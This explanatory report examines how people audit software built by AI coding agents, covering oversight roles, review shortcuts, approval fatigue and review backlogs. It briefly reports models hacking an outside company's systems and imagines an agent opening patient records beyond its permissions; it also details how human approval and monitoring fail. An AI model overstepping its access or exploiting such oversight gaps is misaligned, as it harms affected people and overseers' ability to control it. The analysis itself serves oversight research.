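# Auditing projects run by AI agents: what the human auditor needs and whether auditing can keep pace

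## What it means to audit work done by agents

An AI agent is a computer system that pursues a goal over many steps, using tools such as a file editor or a web browser. Unlike a chatbot that only answers questions, it acts on files, programs and services. Since 2025, agents have taken over much of the work in some software projects, from the first plan to the finished program, and the people responsible read a shrinking share of that work. They audit it instead, which means examining a selection of the evidence, comparing it with a standard and judging the work as a whole. The auditor is whoever does this and answers for the result, whatever their job title.

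### One request, handled twice

Suppose a medical clinic's patients want to reschedule appointments by replying to reminder texts. Every request for a feature like this goes through a project lifecycle, whose stages are requirements, design, building, checking, release and maintenance.

Suppose first that people do the work. A product manager talks to the receptionists and writes down what the feature must do; for instance, nobody may move an appointment less than 24 hours before it starts. A senior programmer decides which parts of the system have to change, and a second programmer writes the code. The team keeps one shared copy of all its code, which nobody edits directly. The programmer works on a private copy and then submits a pull request, a set of proposed changes that shows line by line what will be added and removed. It comes with tests, which are small programs that run the new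 code on a known input and compare the result with the right answer. One test checks that a reply arriving 23 hours before an appointment doesn't move it. A colleague reads the pull request, asks two questions and approves it, and the changes merge into the shared code. The release then makes the new version available to patients. Maintenance continues after that, as when somebody fixes a fault months later that appears when the clocks change.

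People made decisions at every stage and wrote down only a few. While building the feature, the programmer noticed that a mother and her son might share a phone number, and walked over to reception to ask whose appointment a reply from that number should move.

The same request can also go to agents. The product manager types two sentences. An agent reads the existing code, drafts a plan, edits eleven files, writes tests, runs them, fixes what fails and opens a pull request. Present systems can do all of this, judging by their description in *Beyond Code Generation* (Bhati, 2026), a synthesis of other people's research. A reviewing agent comments on the changes, and the first agent revises them. The product manager approves the merge and authorises the release.

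Those two approvals and the original request are the human decisions that are easy to see. Somebody also decided earlier, when setting up the agent, whether it may open patient records and whether it may send real text messages. *AI-driven Software Development* (Mandl and Mandl, 2026) uses the word "harness" for the setup around a model that determines what information it receives, which actions it may take, how its results are checked and where a person must still decide.

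The agent settled the question of the shared phone number somehow, perhaps without treating it as a question. If any sign of the choice survives outside the code, it is in the trace, the recorded sequence of the agent's messages, tool calls and results. Nobody at the clinic will know there was anything to decide unless someone reads the trace or tests what happens with a shared number.

### Four places for a person to stand

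A person can relate to this work in four ways, which differ in what the person examines and when.

| Role | What the person examines | When |
|---|---|---|
| Doing the work | All of it, in the course of making it | Throughout |
| Approving each step | One proposed action or one pull request | Before it takes effect |
| Monitoring | The stream of an agent's actions | While the agent works, with the option to interrupt |
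| Auditing | Selected evidence about a whole body of work | At a set stage or afterwards |

Programmers usually call the approval of a pull request a review. Even many reviews don't add up to an audit, because forty pull requests can each be sound while the project as a whole drifts from its purpose, or while two of them solve the same problem in incompatible ways. An audit can cover the whole project, but if it comes after release, patients will already have received the wrong messages by the time anyone finds the fault.

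One person may fill all four roles in a single day, and software can fill some of them. At Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, an automated monitor checks every agent action before it runs, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* (2026). The person in charge of such a system also has to audit the monitor.

People were studying how humans could supervise machines long before language models. In the 1960s, Thomas Sheridan, an engineer at MIT, and William Ferrell studied remotely controlled mechanical arms. A radio signal takes more than two seconds to reach the Moon and return, so an operator on Earth cannot steer an arm there continuously. Operators made a small move, waited to see the result, and moved again. In 1967, Sheridan and Ferrell proposed supervisory control, in which the operator sends a goal to a computer near the arm and the computer carries out the movements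 using its own sensors. Sheridan later divided the supervisor's job into five functions: planning the task, teaching the computer what to do, monitoring it, intervening when something goes wrong, and learning from the experience.

Sheridan and William Verplank also set out a scale of ten levels of automation in 1978, and part of it maps well onto the roles above. At level five the computer picks an action and carries it out if the human approves. At level six the human has a limited time to veto the action before the computer proceeds. At level seven the computer does the whole job and then always informs the human, and at level eight it informs the human only on request. Approval and monitoring belong to levels five and six. From level seven upwards the person is in the auditor's position, depending on an account of finished work.

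The analogy is limited because Sheridan's operator could see whether the robot arm had picked up the rock, but a supervisor can't see as directly whether a pull request that touches eleven files does what it should. A supervisor who has stopped programming also loses some of the skill needed to read the code.

### The parts of an audit

Financial auditors have the most settled practice, and their work has five parts that also apply to auditing agents' work. Suppose a company's accounts record £12 million in unpaid customer invoices. The auditor needs *criteria*, which here are the accounting rules on when a company may count an invoice as money owed to it. She also needs *evidence*, preferably not produced by the company, so she writes to customers to ask what they owe. She takes a *sample* of perhaps 60 of the company's 9,000 invoices, chosen so that the result supports an inference about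 the rest. She has *independence* because she did not keep the books, owns no shares in the company and does not report to the sales manager. Finally, she states a *conclusion* and is answerable for it.

Auditors have long argued about the wording of that conclusion. A financial auditor offers "reasonable assurance" that the accounts contain no material misstatement, meaning no error large enough to change a reader's decisions, but she does not certify every invoice. She can qualify her opinion if the accounts are wrong in one respect, give an adverse opinion if they are wrong throughout, or decline to give any opinion, which auditors call a disclaimer, if she cannot obtain enough evidence.

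Each part of an audit becomes harder when agents have done the work. The only criteria for the clinic's feature are two typed sentences. The agent produced most of the evidence, including the tests. The product manager who approved the merge has a stake in its success, so she is a poor choice for independent auditor. Software teams also rarely issue disclaimers, since they usually just decide whether to merge a change.

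### How far delegation has gone

Anthropic has published unusually detailed figures on its own use of agents. They are self-reported, and they measure different things.

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) states that Claude authored more than 80% of the code merged into the company's codebase as of May 2026, up from the low single digits before February 2025. According to Business Standard's *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs*, the prospectus for Anthropic's planned share offering reports that Claude wrote more than 90% of contributions to the codebase in September 2026. Infobae's *Claude escribió más del 90% del código de Anthropic en septiembre* (2026) notes that the prospectus does not define a "contribution", which might be a line, a modification or a whole set of changes, or indicate how much generated code reaches users without human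 retouching. Anthropic also acknowledges in the prospectus that third parties have not verified several of its operating metrics. Because the first figure covers merged code and the second covers contributions, the increase from 80% to 90% may combine real growth with a different way of counting.

Code authorship is a poor guide to who decided what the code should do, and Anthropic's second measure comes closer. The company estimates that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development as of August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. Mint explains that "leads" is level AL4 on a scale from the research organisation Epoch AI, which runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (full autonomy). At AL3, the AI performs large portions of a task under close human direction. At AL4, it completes most of a task from a high-level prompt while a human supervises. More than 90% of the work is at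 AL3 or above. Anthropic places none of it at AL5, where a system would find a problem, solve it and deploy the solution with no person involved.

Anthropic derived these shares from internal work records such as Slack messages, and says in its September post on the measurements that its own models made the ratings. So the 26% is an AI developer's estimate of how much of the work its own AI leads, based on that AI's ratings. The estimate may be roughly right, but a financial auditor would not accept it without other evidence.

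METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, spent eleven weeks examining how far AI has sped up research at Anthropic. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026), METR found that human researchers remain in control and that much of the acceleration comes from their use of models as research assistants, though with "some signs that fully autonomous contributions will play a larger role soon". That fits a company in which AI leads a quarter of the work better than one in which AI has taken over. But Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information, and METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that the company removed a majority of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative, so the public must take much of the basis for this independent conclusion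 on trust.

Agent work can also be measured in hours. Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?* reports that in March 2026 the combined working hours of Anthropic's agents passed those of its staff for the first time. By August, the agents that employees directed interactively were logging six times as many hours as the people directing them. *Anthropic сократила джуниор-специалистов среди технических сотрудников с 27% до 9%* (2026), an article on the Russian site iXBT, cautions that these are hours of computation and tool use. They do not show how much useful work the agents produced.

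Anthropic is unlikely to be typical. Google reported in 2024 that AI generated more than a quarter of its new code, which engineers then reviewed (cited in Mandl and Mandl). Bhati summarises a Stanford dataset of 6,000 real sessions with coding agents. Agents wrote virtually all the code that users kept in 41% of the sessions, while in 23% humans wrote all of it themselves, even with an agent at hand.

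### Directing and verifying

Kohl and Carro (2026) argue in *When Code Becomes Abundant* that if agents write most of the code, the work left for people is mainly orchestration and verification. Orchestration means expressing goals, limits and trade-offs in a form that can guide automated production. Verification means continually checking that the resulting system does what its owners intended.

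Their argument starts from two pressures. AI makes code cheap to produce, while energy costs, slowing progress in computer hardware and stricter regulation make faulty or wasteful software more expensive to run. Judgement about what should exist, and whether it behaves properly, then replaces code production as the scarce resource. The familiar tasks remain but serve new purposes. Architecture, the division of a system into parts, becomes a way to limit what agents can build and to trace who decided what. Tests become the main reason to trust code that people cannot vouch for by reading.

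Kohl and Carro call the central danger "accountability collapse", the erosion of the links between human decisions and a system's behaviour. In their hypothetical example, a financial firm has an AI regenerate its risk software every week, and one version contributes to a $50 million loss. In one version of the example, the code from the day of the incident is gone. In the other, the firm can rebuild that code exactly, but dozens of later rounds have overwritten the prompts, constraints and human overrides that shaped it, so investigators cannot say why it took that form or who chose it. Kohl and Carro propose keeping logs of intent alongside the code, reviewing the architecture before and after each round of generation, and having "regeneration auditors" trace decisions from one version to the next.

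This four-page position paper offers little measurement, and the best support for its thesis comes from elsewhere. At Anthropic, setting up, directing and supervising AI systems rose from 10% of interactive AI sessions in autumn 2025 to 22% in spring 2026, according to a study reported by Business Today. The same study found that managers doubled their number of code commits, the saved changes that programmers make. This fits the thesis less well, because some people who used to direct work now also produce it. Kohl and Carro are probably right about where the scarce effort lies, but the division between those who direct and those who make is less clean than two poles suggest. Anthropic expects human review to become the bottleneck if people cannot read code as fast as Claude writes it.

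### The auditor's questions

For the clinic, as for any project that agents carry out, an auditor has four questions to answer, and each calls for different evidence.

Tests are poor evidence that the agents built the right thing. The agents wrote them from their own reading of the request, so if they misread it, the tests will confirm the misreading. The auditor has to go back to the receptionists and patients, or to a record of what they wanted.

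Tests and the system's behaviour in use both help an auditor judge whether it works. Bhati points out that a benchmark for ranking coding agents usually starts from a well-formed task and stops when a hidden set of tests passes, whereas a company starts with incomplete requirements and continues through security review, deployment and maintenance.

Part of an audit is checking whether the agents stayed within their permissions, which can't be judged from the quality of the finished feature. An agent could open real patient records to test its code, produce an excellent result and leave no sign of the intrusion in the pull request. The evidence would be in traces and access logs. This is a practical concern. *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* (Ghaffary, 2026) reports that OpenAI paused some training in 2026 after it found that its models had hacked the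 systems of Hugging Face, an outside company.

The auditor also states what remains unknown, by reporting coverage, the share of the work that a check examined, and naming the gaps that matter. For the clinic, the auditor might report that they read the plan and three of the eleven changed files, ran the tests, and searched the access log for patient records, but did not establish whose appointment moves when two patients share a phone.

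## How people supervise coding agents today

Programmers were the first people to supervise agents in large numbers, and they have mostly worked out their own methods. Interviews and surveys record what programmers believe they do, while usage records from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, show some of their actual behavior.

### Before, during and after the run

Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 experienced developers for about an hour each in July and August 2025. All but one used agents at work several times a week. The researchers, all at Microsoft, asked what the developers did before, during and after an agent's run, and sorted the answers into four kinds of work. They offered no definition of oversight.

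Control in advance means setting limits and standing instructions before giving the agent any task. One developer kept a list of things the agent must never delete. Another maintained a file explaining the whole project to the agent and considered it the most important part of the setup. Others kept the default settings. Several felt they had little control anyway, including one whose agent came from another team, which had probably also chosen the model.

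In joint planning, the developer and the agent draft a plan together, argue over it, and divide the task into pieces small enough to test separately. One developer learned to do this after an agent left to itself kept making important technical decisions in one part of the project, losing track of them hours later, and deciding differently elsewhere. Planning in ordinary language is hard because developers rarely know how much detail to give. For example, if an agent is told to go from X to Y with a break at T, it may write that single stop into the program, while a good programmer would add a setting for how long to stop.

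The developers rarely monitored agents in real time. Most never chose to look at an agent's reasoning while it worked, and the others only glanced at it. They noticed trouble through indirect signs, such as a run that took abnormally long. One developer found that agents he redirected mid-task didn't get back on track, so he now stops the run, rewrites the prompt and starts again.

The developers talked most about reviewing an agent's work afterwards, and how closely they reviewed it depended on what the code was for. One read and approved every line, because his colleagues make decisions that rely on him knowing exactly how the code works. Another was happy to let an agent "run wild" on a demonstration. People read someone else's code more slowly than their own, and they have to reread all of it after each correction, since the agent may have changed something elsewhere while fixing the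 fault.

The work done in advance matters to an auditor because it supplies the criteria for the audit. If the clinic's product manager and the agent had agreed a plan stating whose appointment moves when two patients share a phone, the auditor could compare the code with it. Dhanorkar and colleagues concede that their division into before, during and after partly reflects the questions they asked, but people also concentrated on the plan in a much larger study. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions between October 2025 and April 2026. An AI model read the transcripts and attributed each decision to the person or to Claude. On average, people made about 70% of the planning decisions (what to do, and what counts as done) but only 20% of the execution decisions (which files to change, what code to write). Each message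 from a person led to around ten actions by the agent, with about twelve in sessions where the person seemed to know the subject well and about five in novices' sessions.

### Shortcuts in review

Few of the 17 developers had time to read everything, and Dhanorkar and colleagues describe four shortcuts that they used instead.

Several developers judged the work by its plan. One read the plan, objected to anything he disliked, and didn't care what the agent did in between. This is safe only if agents keep to their plans, which the interviews give reason to doubt. One developer had seen the agent go off on tangents, and another estimated that it was wrong about its own reasons 10% of the time, with full confidence. An agent can also follow a flawed plan. For example, a reviewer could approve "A reply moves the sender's appointment" without considering a mother and son who share a phone.

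Developers treated passing tests as evidence that the code was correct. One went further and argued that if people take full responsibility for the tests, and the tests capture exactly what the product manager wants, then nobody needs to look at the code again, and an AI can regenerate all of it whenever the requirements change. The argument requires complete tests, but tests cover only the cases somebody thought of. For example, the clinic's test of a reply sent 23 hours before an appointment can pass even though the same rule fails on the weekend the clocks change.

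Many developers skimmed the agent's code. One read only the signatures of the new methods (the lines that name each method and state its inputs and outputs) and asked the agent about any that looked unnecessary. He then checked that the agent's changes matched its summary. Another had the agent draw a diagram of how data moved through a large pull request. Skimming helps developers find code that looks odd, but they can easily miss a wrong calculation in a method with a sensible name, or a safeguard that the agent forgot to write.

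The last shortcut was to trust the agent when working with an unfamiliar language or library. One developer shipped a feature in Go, a programming language he had not known a month earlier, after reading every line and finding that it "looked legit". Another said that with an unfamiliar library there was usually no choice but to trust the model. Dhanorkar and colleagues see signs here of automation bias, the tendency to accept an automated system's output without enough checking, in situations where people are least able to catch a mistake. One developer gave the same prompt to two agents and felt safer when they agreed. Comparing agents helps if their errors are independent, but two models that learned from similar code can misread an ambiguous request in the same way.

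Combining the shortcuts helps less than one might hope, because the same agent may produce the plan, the tests, the summary and the diagram. If it misread the request, all four may reflect that mistake, and a reviewer who consults them all may still miss it.

The researchers disagreed at first, with one seeing the shortcuts as risky and another seeing them as a way of coping, but they eventually agreed to call them imperfect but necessary. That seems right for a developer who has to finish a small change by the afternoon, though the same shortcuts are harder to accept from someone who is responsible for the whole project.

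The study has limits. Twelve of the 17 developers worked at the same company as the researchers, partly because confidentiality agreements made outsiders reluctant to talk. The developers' employers were mostly well funded, and the cost of running agents hardly affected the developers' choices. Interviews can show that a shortcut exists but not how often it lets a fault through.

The tasks were also small. On production software, the developers usually delegated work that took an agent between a few dozen seconds and a minute. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports a similar median of about 45 seconds for a turn in Claude Code, measured from the user's message until the agent stops. But the 99.9th percentile of turn length rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 between October 2025 and January 2026. Developers can leave a 45-second run unmonitored with little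 harm because the result arrives almost at once, but after an unmonitored 45-minute run they have a lot of unseen work to reconstruct.

### Reviewers under load

*Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (Newman, Bird and colleagues, 2026) is a much larger study of code review, conducted a year after those interviews. The researchers interviewed 24 developers, most chosen for their heavy review loads, and surveyed 2,590 others between 29 July and 21 August 2026. All of them worked at one large multinational software company. The paper doesn't name it, but three of the four authors are at Microsoft, so the two studies may well describe the same workplace.

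The survey asked only some of its respondents whether their reviewing had shifted towards higher-level concerns such as intent and design. Of the 322 who answered, 71% agreed that it had and 14% disagreed.

The interviews contain two explanations for the shift. The hopeful one is that AI tools clear up small faults before a person looks, which frees the reviewer to think about whether the change is a good idea. The other is that reviewers can no longer read everything and review only at the level they can still manage, in which case the details may not have been checked at all. Both are probably happening, but the answers about workload suggest that the second is common. Newman and colleagues asked which problems reviewers saw more or less often than before people wrote code with AI, and some reported no change.

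| Problem in review | More often | Less often |
|---|---|---|
| The pull request was too large | 60% | 13% |
| The author could not explain or justify a change | 49% | 26% |
| The reviewer was less thorough than they wanted to be | 47% | 19% |
| The reviewer felt pressure to go faster | 42% | 13% |
| The code was subtly incorrect | 40% | 26% |
| The description lacked needed context | 20% | 47% |

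Keeping up with the volume had become harder for 56% of respondents and easier for 22%. These figures reflect impressions of the load rather than counts of it, and only about 9% of the people who received the survey gave usable answers. In an interview, one developer described an "insidious" change that fixed the reported problem but introduced a fault in the view people nearly always use to read their mail. The team noticed the fault only after the change had gone into the code.

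Reviewers are also tired. Some 56% felt more mentally drained by review than before, while 24% disagreed, and 53% had less patience and focus for it, while 19% disagreed. One interviewee, who was under pressure to stay totally in control, said they had suddenly lost the patience to read line by line. An approval from such a reviewer looks the same in the records as one from somebody who read every line.

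Some authors can't explain their own changes, which is a newer problem. When a reviewer asks why the code does something a certain way, the author replies that the AI did it and they left it like that. One interviewee tried to coach an AI towards the right solution through an author who merely passed the comments along, but the AI never found it. Reviewers had also relied on knowing the author, and checked a change less closely if it came from someone whose code usually works. One reviewer said that when they don't know how much of the work the author did, they have to scrutinize every pull request as they would an intern's.

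The last row of the table shows an improvement, since descriptions lack context less often than they used to. Some interviewees complained that AI-written descriptions leave out why a change was made, though one suggested that AI may have increased the number of pull requests that have a description at all. Descriptions may therefore be improving while the people who submit them know less about the changes. This is awkward for an auditor, who would normally ask the submitter to explain an unclear description.

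The interviewees complained of repeated mistakes and of authors who mishandled their review comments, but survey respondents reported both problems less often than before. Most of the interviewees did an unusual amount of reviewing, and some worked on old code, where AI is less precise, so these problems may be worst for the people who review the most.

The obvious remedy is to have AI help with review, and 82% of respondents had tried it. Among those asked about its effects, 78% thought it had improved the quality of their reviews and 68% the speed. Yet Newman and colleagues found that people who used it had slightly more difficulty keeping up. The correlation is weak and doesn't show that the tools make things worse, since the most likely reason for it is that people with too much to review turn to AI for help. But it is evidence that adding an AI reviewer isn't enough to make the queue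 manageable, which is a separate issue from how reliable such reviewers are. After relying on AI, 46% worried at least half the time that their own review had been insufficient.

Respondents preferred measures that give more work to the author. Asked to pick the two most helpful measures they had seen other than AI review, 27% chose expecting authors to review their own changes before submitting them, by hand or with an AI tool. Another common choice, at 26%, was giving reviewers more context on the author's intent. The study did not measure whether either step reduces faults, but both address the problem of authors who have not understood their own changes.

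### Approving and interrupting

Until August 2026, Claude Code by default asked the user's permission before it ran a command or changed a file, though users could switch these requests off. Anthropic found that users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run with full automatic approval in roughly 20% of sessions, and that by 750 sessions the share had passed 40%. More experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for users with around ten sessions.

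Anthropic interprets the figures as a change in strategy among experienced users. Beginners approve each step and so rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent run and step in when something goes wrong, which the company takes as a sign of "active monitoring". The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* says of the same figures that experienced users grant more freedom but "don't intervene much more often". Both descriptions are defensible, since experienced users interrupted nearly twice as often as beginners but still let the agent run uninterrupted in 91% of turns.

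The optimistic reading may be wrong for two reasons. First, users who approve every step can stop the agent by refusing a request. Once they turn the requests off, they can stop it only by interrupting, so interruptions should rise even if they pay no more attention than before. Second, the figures are rates per turn. If an experienced user's turns contain twice as many actions as a beginner's, then interrupting 9% of turns instead of 5% means slightly fewer interruptions per action.

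Only some interruptions happen because a supervisor caught a mistake. In Claude's own classification of 500,000 interruptions, 32% supplied missing technical context or a correction, 17% came because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much, and 7% came because the user already had enough help to carry on alone.

Inside Anthropic, the number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while Claude's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled. Anthropic presents this as good news too, and it may be. But if more interruptions can mean better supervision and fewer interventions can mean better work, the count alone is a poor measure of supervision. On the company's public API, which other firms use to build their own agents, people were involved in some way in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks and 67% on complex ones. People are less involved in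 complex tasks because approving each step becomes impractical as the number of steps grows.

The case for dropping approval requests is stronger, because they seem to have caught very little. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accept 93% of permission requests, and describes "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives a newer figure of 97%. These rates don't prove carelessness, since most requests are for harmless commands that a careful person would also accept.

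In one experiment, a research vendor had 1,053 paid testers work through a coding session and at one point replaced the text of a permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 of them, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. The testers were not working on their own projects and had little to lose, so real users may do better. Anthropic also published the result in support of a product that replaces these requests with an automated check, which blocked 89% of the same commands. But even if real users refused dangerous commands three times as often as the testers did, they would still approve more than half of them.

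Anthropic found that users reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents for approval, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. Users may reject a plan because they prefer another approach, even if they haven't found a fault in it. Still, the higher rate suggests that people think about requests when they care about the decision and the requests are few. This fits the effort that the developers at Microsoft and elsewhere put into planning.

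The fall in approvals is probably no great loss, but the rise in interruptions doesn't show that supervision has improved. To show that, somebody would have to plant a dangerous action in the middle of a run where no one is approving actions, and count how many users stop it. The count might well be low, since most of the developers in the 2025 interviews hardly watched their agents. More likely, people supervise individual actions less than they did and focus on plans and results, which is an improvement only if something else checks the actions.

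Anthropic made the automated check the default for new Claude Code sessions on several plans from 14 August 2026, and announced in October that most of its other apps would follow. It still recommends that people review the agent's actions themselves for high-stakes changes to live systems. An auditor who finds 300 approvals in a project's log should not report them as 300 checks. A rejected plan, or a correction made mid-run with a stated reason, is much better evidence that somebody was paying attention.

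## How much agents produce and how much people can review

Whether reviewers can keep up depends on how much work agents produce in an hour (G) and how much people can properly examine in an hour (R), both measured in the same unit, such as lines of code. If R is at least as large as G, people can examine everything. If G is larger and work has to wait for a reviewer, a backlog grows by G − R every hour. If G is larger but work can go ahead without review, people examine only a fraction R/G of it.

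Suppose the clinic's agents change 3,000 lines a day, and the one colleague who reviews them can read 300 lines an hour for four hours a day, or 1,200 lines. After ten working days, she has read 40% of the changes. The other 18,000 lines either go unreviewed or wait for her, and reading them would take another 15 working days.

R also changes in practice. A change sent back for correction has to be read again. If the share of changes the reviewer sends back at each reading rises from a fifth to two fifths, the average number of readings per change rises from 1.25 to 1.67. Her effective capacity falls by a quarter, although she reads as fast as before. She can also raise R by reading less carefully, so a team can keep reporting 100% coverage while its approvals become less reliable.

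### Half a million lines in eleven days

Jarred Sumner created Bun, a program that runs JavaScript outside a web browser. He reports that agents ported 535,496 lines of its source code from the programming language Zig to Rust in 11 days, supervised by one engineer.

Research on code inspection gives a rough idea of how fast a person can read code carefully. Chris Kemerer and Mark Paulk found in 2009 that 200 lines an hour or slower was an effective rate, at which reviewers caught more than half of the defects. A 2006 study at Cisco by SmartBear, which sells review software, found that results got worse somewhere above 400 lines an hour. At 200 to 400 lines an hour, a person would need about 1,340 to 2,680 hours, or 33 to 67 working weeks, to read 535,496 lines, and might still miss nearly half of the defects.

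If the supervising engineer had done nothing but read for eleven eight-hour days, they could have covered 17,600 to 35,200 lines, or 3% to 7% of the total. Reading all of it in that time would have taken 15 to 30 people. This estimate is crude because it counts the lines of Zig, and a reviewer would have to read the Rust, probably with the Zig alongside, but no plausible correction would close the gap.

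A port is unusually easy to check without reading the code. The old version shows what the program should do, so people can run the same tests on both versions and compare the results. Bun's tests are mostly JavaScript and TypeScript programs, which work the same way whatever language Bun is written in. The Rust compiler also rejects some memory errors that Zig's compiler lets through, except in code the programmer marks as unsafe. The clinic's rescheduling feature has no old version to compare with, so its auditor would be much worse off reading a similar share of the code.

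### A company that set out to double its output

In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to use AI to double their productivity within twelve months, measured by merged pull requests per engineer per month. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studies the records of 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. The company did not limit the use of its AI tools and had many new code repositories, so its gains are probably larger than most companies would see.

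The researchers used a technique called staggered difference-in-differences to estimate how much of the growth came from AI. They compared each developer's output before and after that person started using the tools, then compared this change with the change among colleagues whose AI use stayed the same in those months. If a developer's output rises to 1.5 times its old level after she adopts AI, while her colleagues' output rises to 1.1 times, the method attributes a factor of about 1.36 (1.5 ÷ 1.1) to AI. Because developers started at different times, a busy month for the whole company is less likely to be mistaken for an effect of AI.

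On this basis, output rose by about 12% when a developer started using AI and kept rising with use, reaching about 1.5 times the old level on the researchers' preferred estimate. The size of the effect is uncertain, because other versions of the calculation put the average effect of adoption between 14% and 42%, and one of them was not statistically significant. Another source of uncertainty is that developers chose when to start using AI. In addition, 36 of the 113 people in the comparison group, who supposedly never used AI, had submitted at least one pull request with the company's "created by AI" label, which would make the estimate too low.

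The findings on review have weaker support because they come from comparing one company with its own past, without a second company as a control. They are still the most detailed record available of what happens when G exceeds R.

| Measure | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests across the company | Baseline | 3.1 times |
| Developers acting as reviewers | Baseline | 1.5 times |
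| Pull requests with at least one human review | 89% | 68% |
| Pull requests with an automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |
| Pull requests with a written comment from a human reviewer | about 39% | about 21% |
| Pull requests that people only approved, without comment | about 50% | about 50% |

If each reviewer had kept working at the old rate, coverage would have fallen to 1.5/3.1 of its earlier level. For reviews with a written comment, that predicts a fall from 39% to 19%, close to the actual figure of 21%. For human review of any kind, it predicts a fall from 89% to 43%, but coverage fell only to 68% because reviewers approved more pull requests without comment. The typical reviewer wrote comments on about three pull requests a month throughout, while the number they approved without comment roughly doubled.

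Reviewers can read a change carefully and approve it without comment, particularly if it is small. But they are unlikely to have found twice as much time for careful reading and none for extra comments. The 68% is therefore an upper limit on how much of the work people really examined. The share of changes that no person reviewed rose from 11% to 32% while the total tripled, so the number of unreviewed changes grew roughly ninefold.

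Pull requests also became larger, so counting them understates how much there is to read. The median pull request grew from 35 changed lines to 61, and the average developer's monthly total rose from 5,246 lines to 12,505.

The company first developed a review backlog and then lost review coverage. During 2025, the time within which 90% of pull requests with written comments were finished, counted from the first saved change, rose from about 63 hours to a peak of about 114. In 2026 the figure for all pull requests fell, but for those with written comments it stayed around 73 hours, still longer than at the start. He and colleagues conclude that the company caught up by routing work around human review. Late in the period, it had begun to let some changes through with an AI review and an automatic approval.

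Pull requests with the AI label were about as likely to get a human review as others by the same author in the same month. They drew about 9% more human comments and took about 20% longer from the first human review to the end. By April 2026 around 90% of pull requests carried the label, so the loss of review coverage affected the company's work as a whole.

### Longer queues at 700 companies

Fiona Chen and James Stratton of Harvard studied a much larger group of companies. According to Infobae's *Aumenta el reemplazo de programadores y desarrolladores de software por agentes* (2026), they had records of 300 million work events from more than 700,000 employees at over 700 software companies, from 2021 to March 2026. The data came from Jellyfish, a platform that measures the work of engineering teams. TecnoAndroid's *Agenti AI di programmazione, Harvard* describes a design like the one above,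 with companies instead of individual developers. Chen and Stratton used direct usage data and activity on the code-hosting site GitHub to work out when each company started using AI, then compared its results before and after.

Companies produced 30% more lines of code and 23% more pull requests after they brought in agents. The average time from submitting a pull request to merging it rose by 49%, from 7.03 to 10.48 days, according to TechRadar's *AI agents are great at writing new code*. That time includes waiting and corrections by the author, so it doesn't measure how long anyone spent reading.

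The two increases compound. The average number of items waiting in a steady queue equals the arrival rate multiplied by the average wait (Little's law), so a company with 23% more pull requests, each open 49% longer, has about 83% more of them open at any moment. If it had been submitting 100 a day, each open for about a week, its open pull requests would rise from about 700 to nearly 1,300.

These companies mostly responded with more human review. The share of employees who review code rose by 14%, and comments per pull request rose by 35%. Reviewers also asked for changes in nearly twice as large a share of pull requests, which means more rereading. AI did little of the reviewing, although 80% of the companies used it for review in some form by March 2026. It wrote about 23% of review comments. Infobae reports that it took part in 10.8% of pull requests, while the French Developpez article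 *Les agents IA de codage produisent plus de code* says it carried out 10.8% of reviews. Either way, the figure is far below the 84% at the company with the doubling target.

UA.News' *AI agents increased code volume, not software releases* reports that the extra code came with no statistically significant change in how fast companies closed tasks and larger features in their planning systems, and no change in the size or complexity of those tasks. If that is right, an auditor has about 30% more code to read for each finished feature.

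The longer waits are open to dispute. Jellyfish published a post about a preliminary version of the paper, which covered 100,000 engineers at 500 companies. It described pull requests as moving through faster and said its own data agreed. The later paper covers more companies, and the slowdown may have come with agents that write whole changes by themselves. Chen and Stratton expect the bottleneck to shrink if AI code improves enough to need less human review, though Infobae reports that their data show no such improvement yet.

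Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) reach a similar result by another route in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI and human effort, which means that neither can easily replace the other. If the two start out equally important and human effort stays fixed, the standard constant-elasticity formula implies that doubling AI effort raises output by 21%, and even unlimited AI effort raises it by only 26%. The equal starting point is an assumption for illustration, and human effort includes more than review, but the estimate helps explain how code can pile up while releases barely increase.

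### Open-source AI projects

Both studies used private company data. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) used public records from 2,135 repositories belonging to 224 organisations that develop AI. It compared the first quarter of 2024, before coding agents were in common use, with the nine months from October 2025 to June 2026. Bodkin and colleagues had an interest in finding a decline, because it would support their proposal to test whether developers understand the work they approve.

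Pull requests counted as AI-written if they had a trace left by an AI tool, such as a line in the commit naming Claude or Cursor as co-author. By spring 2026, about 17% of pull requests had such a trace. The true share is higher because some tools leave no trace and some projects erase it, so the "non-AI" group also contains AI-written work.

If every pull request counts equally, people reviewed 71% of AI pull requests and 79% of others in June 2026. The typical monthly gap was about eight percentage points. But the gap disappears if each repository is weighted by its number of regular contributors, which makes the June rates 78.1% and 78.2%.

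An invented example shows how both results can be true. One project has ten regular contributors, merges 100 AI-written changes and reviews 80 of them. Another has a single contributor and merges the same number, but only 20 are reviewed. The overall review rate is 50% if every change counts equally, and about 75% if each project is weighted by its number of contributors. So the gap in the real data comes from projects that merge a lot of AI-written code relative to the number of people working on them. Most contributors work in projects where AI changes get reviewed about as often as any others.

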